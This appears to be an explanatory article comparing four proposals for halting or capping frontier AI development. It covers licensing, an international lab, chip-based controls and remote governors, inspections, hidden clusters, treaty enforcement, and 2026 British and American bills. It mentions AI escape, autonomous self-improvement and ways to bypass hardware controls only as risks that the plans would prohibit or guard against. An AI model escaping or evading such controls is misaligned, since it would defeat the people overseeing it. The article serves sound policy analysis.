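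ControlAI would require a training license and a safety case. The ban on escape is a bigger obstacle, since the assistant needs access to outside networks to do its job, and a regulator could forbid that access even if the customer had authorized it. Making the model smaller might not help, since Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a system that outperforms remote workers should count as having crossed the compute threshold.

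PauseAI would block the assistant because it exceeds GPT-4 and nobody can guarantee its safety. The MIRI draft would ban the new model, but the company could build a similar product on an existing one. The company could write better prompts, connect the existing model to ordinary software, and do limited further training with approved techniques.

The MIRI proposal sets the strictest limit on new models but is the most lenient toward products already on the market. It would leave the assistants of 2025 on sale without a safety case, while Aguirre would require many of them to qualify for a license. He already counts OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, and an agent built on such a model could easily be strong in autonomy and generality too. A government mainly worried about extinction might prefer the MIRI approach, while one worried about fraud, job losses or accidents would get more protection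 from Aguirre's.

### Who could work at the frontier, and until when?

Under Aguirre's plan, any company with the necessary approvals could develop AI up to the cap. ControlAI would let licensed companies continue within tighter limits and reserve more advanced research for a single international laboratory, GUARD (the Global Unit for AI Research and Development). The idea comes from *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which proposed a multinational consortium called MAGIC. GUARD would have the kind of security used for state secrets, and member countries would share what it had proved safe. Some results might go only to their governments, since even a controllable biology tool could help someone design a pathogen. PauseAI and the MIRI team would, for now, bar everyone from building AI more powerful than today's most advanced systems.

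The plans also differ in how their restrictions would end. Aguirre's RT-3 restrictions could end for individual systems whenever their developers produced convincing safety cases. Raising the cap would take an international agreement, and he wants any decision to build AGI to follow a global discussion. ControlAI's 20 years is a planning target, which Miotti calls a "forcing function" because it makes policymakers check whether their measures would hold that long. Once scientists could say where superintelligence begins, developers would stop a safe distance short of it. PauseAI sets no end date.

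The MIRI agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. Changing the agreement would require consensus on a council that at first consists of the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in place as long as both remained members.

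These conditions are partly circular, because researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems more capable than any they were allowed to build. They could learn a lot from existing models, but the hardest problems may appear only in stronger ones. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by including a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. The best argument for GUARD is that it would fill that role from early on.

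### One laboratory or many competitors?

The main objection to GUARD is that it would concentrate power. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research nonprofit Forethought, compares an international project with regulated private companies. A monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, and government involvement could improve security. But centralization could also lead to abuse of power and less innovation. In a note on AGI and world government, Forethought adds that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI improved fast enough after that. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies under explicitly temporary arrangements. GUARD would have difficulty meeting that standard because ControlAI's plan depends on rival nuclear powers cooperating.

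Scher and colleagues answer a similar charge by arguing that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built. This argument works well for a halt, under which nobody would have such a system, but less well for GUARD, which by design would have more capable AI than anyone else. ControlAI would limit the danger by forbidding superintelligence and sharing the benefits, but outsiders would have no comparable system for checking GUARD's work.

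Licensed competition has the opposite problem, because companies would still race up to the cap and each would have a commercial reason to overstate its safety case. How serious this is depends on when developers must provide safety guarantees, and Aguirre is inconsistent about that. In his policy chapter, the most dangerous systems need quantitative guarantees before anyone develops them. In the appendixes, an RT-3 developer needs only an approved plan before training and provides the guarantee before deployment. The looser version would let several companies train AGI and then look for evidence that it was safe, a sequence Aguirre calls "a dangerous road". He mentions a ban on autonomous self-improvement only in a note, where he says it would be wise.

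Licensed competition looks safer than GUARD if it requires guarantees before training and firmly bans self-improvement. A regulator that makes a mistake about one company can still revoke its license, and no single institution holds all the most capable systems. Without those two rules, the racing objection is the more serious one, because a company could use its licensed system to build the next, and a regulator might learn of the danger only after the training run had finished.

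## How would the limits become international, and who would enforce them?

A company that dislikes a national limit on AI can move its training abroad, so all four plans end with an agreement between countries. They differ on what should come first.

Keep the Future Human proposes that the United States act first. Its government would ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. It would press other governments to do the same, and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, American developers would have to register large training runs and chip makers would have to build in controls. The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy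 Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world. The new agency and its member countries would agree on the limits, which would have the force of law in those countries.

A conditional pause would be an easy first step, because Aguirre's cap was above every known training run when he proposed it. As worded, though, the pause could miss a foreign developer that has no American business but uses chips designed in California and made in Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories. To cover such developers, the United States would have to extend the pause to chips made with American designs or technology, as it already does with its export controls.

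Scher and colleagues doubt that a pause by one country would work for long. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pact with no enforcement elsewhere would gain a couple of years. In a talk the same year, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that if American companies instead raced to stay ahead of China, their lead might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

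The MIRI draft starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. Their council would set policy, and a technical body would run the system day to day. Other countries would join later, and some might get seats on the council. Taiwan, which China claims as its own, could accept inspections without signing. It already does this for its nuclear sites, through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

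PauseAI hopes that a summit of national leaders will produce its treaty. Making the treaty wait for every UN member to sign would be risky, because a single government could hold it up. The MIRI team estimates that the national pauses PauseAI wants in the meantime would gain only months unless other countries followed. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* has a similar problem, because its international institutions come only in the second phase.

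All these routes require the US and Chinese governments to change their minds. Aguirre thinks each must decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence, and an agreement can then assure each that the other is keeping to that decision. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop. They would reach the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, so their first steps might closely resemble Aguirre's register of training runs.

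### How could one country check another?

Aguirre would put much of the enforcement inside the chips. A modern phone runs only approved system software and is useless to a thief, because cryptography ties the software to the hardware. In his policy chapter, he proposes using the same technique in AI chips:

- A chip could work only in approved locations.
- It could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
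- It could perform a fixed amount of computation and then need new permission to continue.
- It could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a training run.

For large clusters, a remote "governor" would receive figures on how much computation took place and renew permission at regular intervals. If it withheld permission, the model would stop running. The governor would have no direct access to the data or the model, and outsiders could inspect the monitoring software. Aguirre argues that this avoids intrusive surveillance, since only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, but he still expects protests about privacy.

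Aguirre also says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues have less trust in it. They think current chips probably have weaknesses that would let an owner bypass the controls, and they cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two. Aguirre's first version may be good enough for an American company that faces prosecution at home, but it is a poor basis for a treaty between rivals, because each could study the chips in its own laboratories.

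The MIRI draft relies on human inspectors until the technology matures. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster above the monitoring threshold, register it and bring it into a declared site. Companies could keep their large data centers, but owners of small clusters might have to move the chips elsewhere and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, where they would use cameras and power measurements and repeat some of the declared computations to check the owner's account. They could also require slow network cables. Training involves much more communication between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow connections can run a model but can hardly train one. Any training run large enough to need approval would need it in writing from both American and Chinese inspectors.

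Secret sites are harder to police. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft would therefore encourage insiders to talk, by voiding their secrecy agreements, banning retaliation and offering asylum to them and their families. Officials would also interview AI researchers, which is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

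Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about another US–China scheme, suggests how complete such checks might be. Auditors would work in data centers and chip factories, and each country could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at audited sites. A low cap needs far better verification than a high one, which is one reason the MIRI draft has to be so intrusive. Suppose a country had the equivalent of a million H100s and hid 1.5% of them, or 15,000. Running at half their peak speed, the hidden chips would reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 hours, but would need more than four years to reach Aguirre's 10²⁷.

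The draft would let a member request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Once the council approved, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would still have its own intelligence service and its inspectors at declared sites, and a veto would look like an admission of guilt. Still, it would be better to bar council members from voting on their own cases.

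A country might also break the agreement openly. Because the draft leaves chips in use, a government that quit could start a large training run almost at once. If members dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving others time to react. Scher and colleagues would instead limit how many new chips members could make. The terms for leaving would matter a great deal, and one of the draft's writers admits having little confidence in them.

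### What happens to countries that stay out?

Aguirre would use export controls to keep the best chips from countries that refused to sign. Countries that joined would get technical help managing their AI. The MIRI draft offers a similar bargain. Members could buy AI chips and run existing models under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else.

The MIRI draft goes much further against a country that ignores the limits. Members would usually start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. An attack would have to be proportionate, and the attacker would have to announce the conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and to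 the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that governments would probably act this way anyway, and that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one.

The threat of attack is the most dangerous part of any of the four plans. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons. The threat could also push a government to build superintelligence faster, if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other countries might then leave the agreement and race too.

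Yet the MIRI team can't easily drop the threat, because its goal allows no exceptions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and gets much of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left and built them too. That counts as a fair record for nuclear weapons, but it would be a failure for the MIRI team's agreement, because the team compares a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

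PauseAI proposes no penalty for a country that refuses to sign. This avoids the risk of war but makes its treaty depend entirely on persuasion.

### Could it work in China?

In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI proposes national regulators that are independent of politicians. According to a red-team analysis, which searched for ways the plan could fail, this is unrealistic in China's one-party state, where regulators face pressure from central government, local government and business. China already enforces its AI rules in uneven campaigns that follow the priorities of the state and the Communist Party.

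Local officials might be an even bigger problem, since their careers depend on growth and investment. During an air pollution campaign between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a successful AI company would have similar reasons to help it evade the limits.

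The critic suggests copying the oversight of China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. The agencies are not independent, but they are competent and accept outside checks, and an AI treaty could require the same. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which sites to open to the IAEA, so this is a precedent for admitting foreign inspectors to declared data centers but not for letting them search a secret military one.

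The objection is most serious for ControlAI. Aguirre's proposal also needs national authorities to approve safety cases, though its chip controls would depend on them less. The MIRI draft largely avoids the problem because the United States and China would send inspectors to each other's data centers.

The critic's last point is that countries keep treaties only while it suits them, and none of the plans has a good answer to it. China has a strong reason to comply as long as it needs foreign chips, but that reason will weaken as its own chip industry grows. The United States already has less to fear from exclusion, and the critic suspects that it and its leading AI companies are currently the bigger obstacle. He would offer treaty members access to advanced chips and a share of the profits from any safe AGI. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody gains by cheating because a race to superintelligence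 has no winner, but that would persuade only a government that already shared their view of the risk.

### A British bill close to ControlAI's plan

In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. ControlAI had drafted it with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a national ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

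The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by its threat to the state instead of comparing it with human intelligence. It means an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralize, displace or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A court could hardly test for this safely, so much of the draft deals with "precursors":

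- Precursor resources are measurable inputs, starting with compute. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their computing power, how much and, as far as they know, for what.
- Precursor skills are the abilities to hack computers, manipulate people into serious harm, obtain money and develop weapons or other dangerous technology, all without real human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in these skills.
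- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The first is automated AI research, which the draft bans outright.

A person who developed superintelligence or pursued a banned accelerant could get life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Inspectors could test a company's AI without letting the company watch. The home secretary could order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule.

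The draft's ban on automated research is clearer than the one in *A Narrow Path*. It applies when AI shapes the goals or methods of research and no human has approved them before each important stage, so engineers could keep using AI to write code. But approval might become a formality. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement in its rules on precursor skills, and it would be stronger if it did the same for research.

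The rule on skills could reach much further. Training that makes a model better at programming often makes it better at hacking too, and the draft presumes a substantial risk whenever a developer's work materially improves a precursor skill. A court could still convict for recklessness only if it found that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. The rule's effect would therefore depend heavily on the precautions the home secretary required.

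Under the draft, the home secretary also "must seek to secure" a worldwide ban with inspections and ways of inducing other countries to join. The government would have to host or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament every year. The draft guarantees a place in these efforts only to Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The home secretary would decide whether to involve China, although no agreement would work without it.

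The bill would ban certain capabilities and self-improvement but set no fixed compute cap, which makes it close to the first phase of *A Narrow Path* without the licenses. It would cover only work done substantially in the United Kingdom. That includes work at Google DeepMind's London laboratory but very little of what American and Chinese companies do at home. The government has refused to back the bill, and a backbencher's bill seldom becomes law without government support.

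### The American bill and the appeals of November

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month. It would prohibit superintelligence and any system with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development, and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bans resemble ControlAI's, and the pause is close to what PauseAI asks of individual countries.

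The magazine Reason made its objection in the title of a November 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. ControlAI's ban on "unbounded" AI is open to the same objection. The MIRI team and PauseAI would want such a law to stop systems close to today's, but that makes it much harder to pass. Casar seems to have drawn a similar lesson, as Reason reports that he wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which might leave most existing products alone. Sanders has not narrowed his demand. In early December he called AI a national emergency and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

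Diplomacy has produced less than either bill would require. On November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal fits PauseAI's hope for a treaty among all UN members, but he can't make any of them negotiate.

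Two weeks earlier, France, Canada and four other countries had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", without deadlines or a common limit on risk. Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building measures of this kind. But neither the United States nor China signed, and the MIRI plan needs both from the start.
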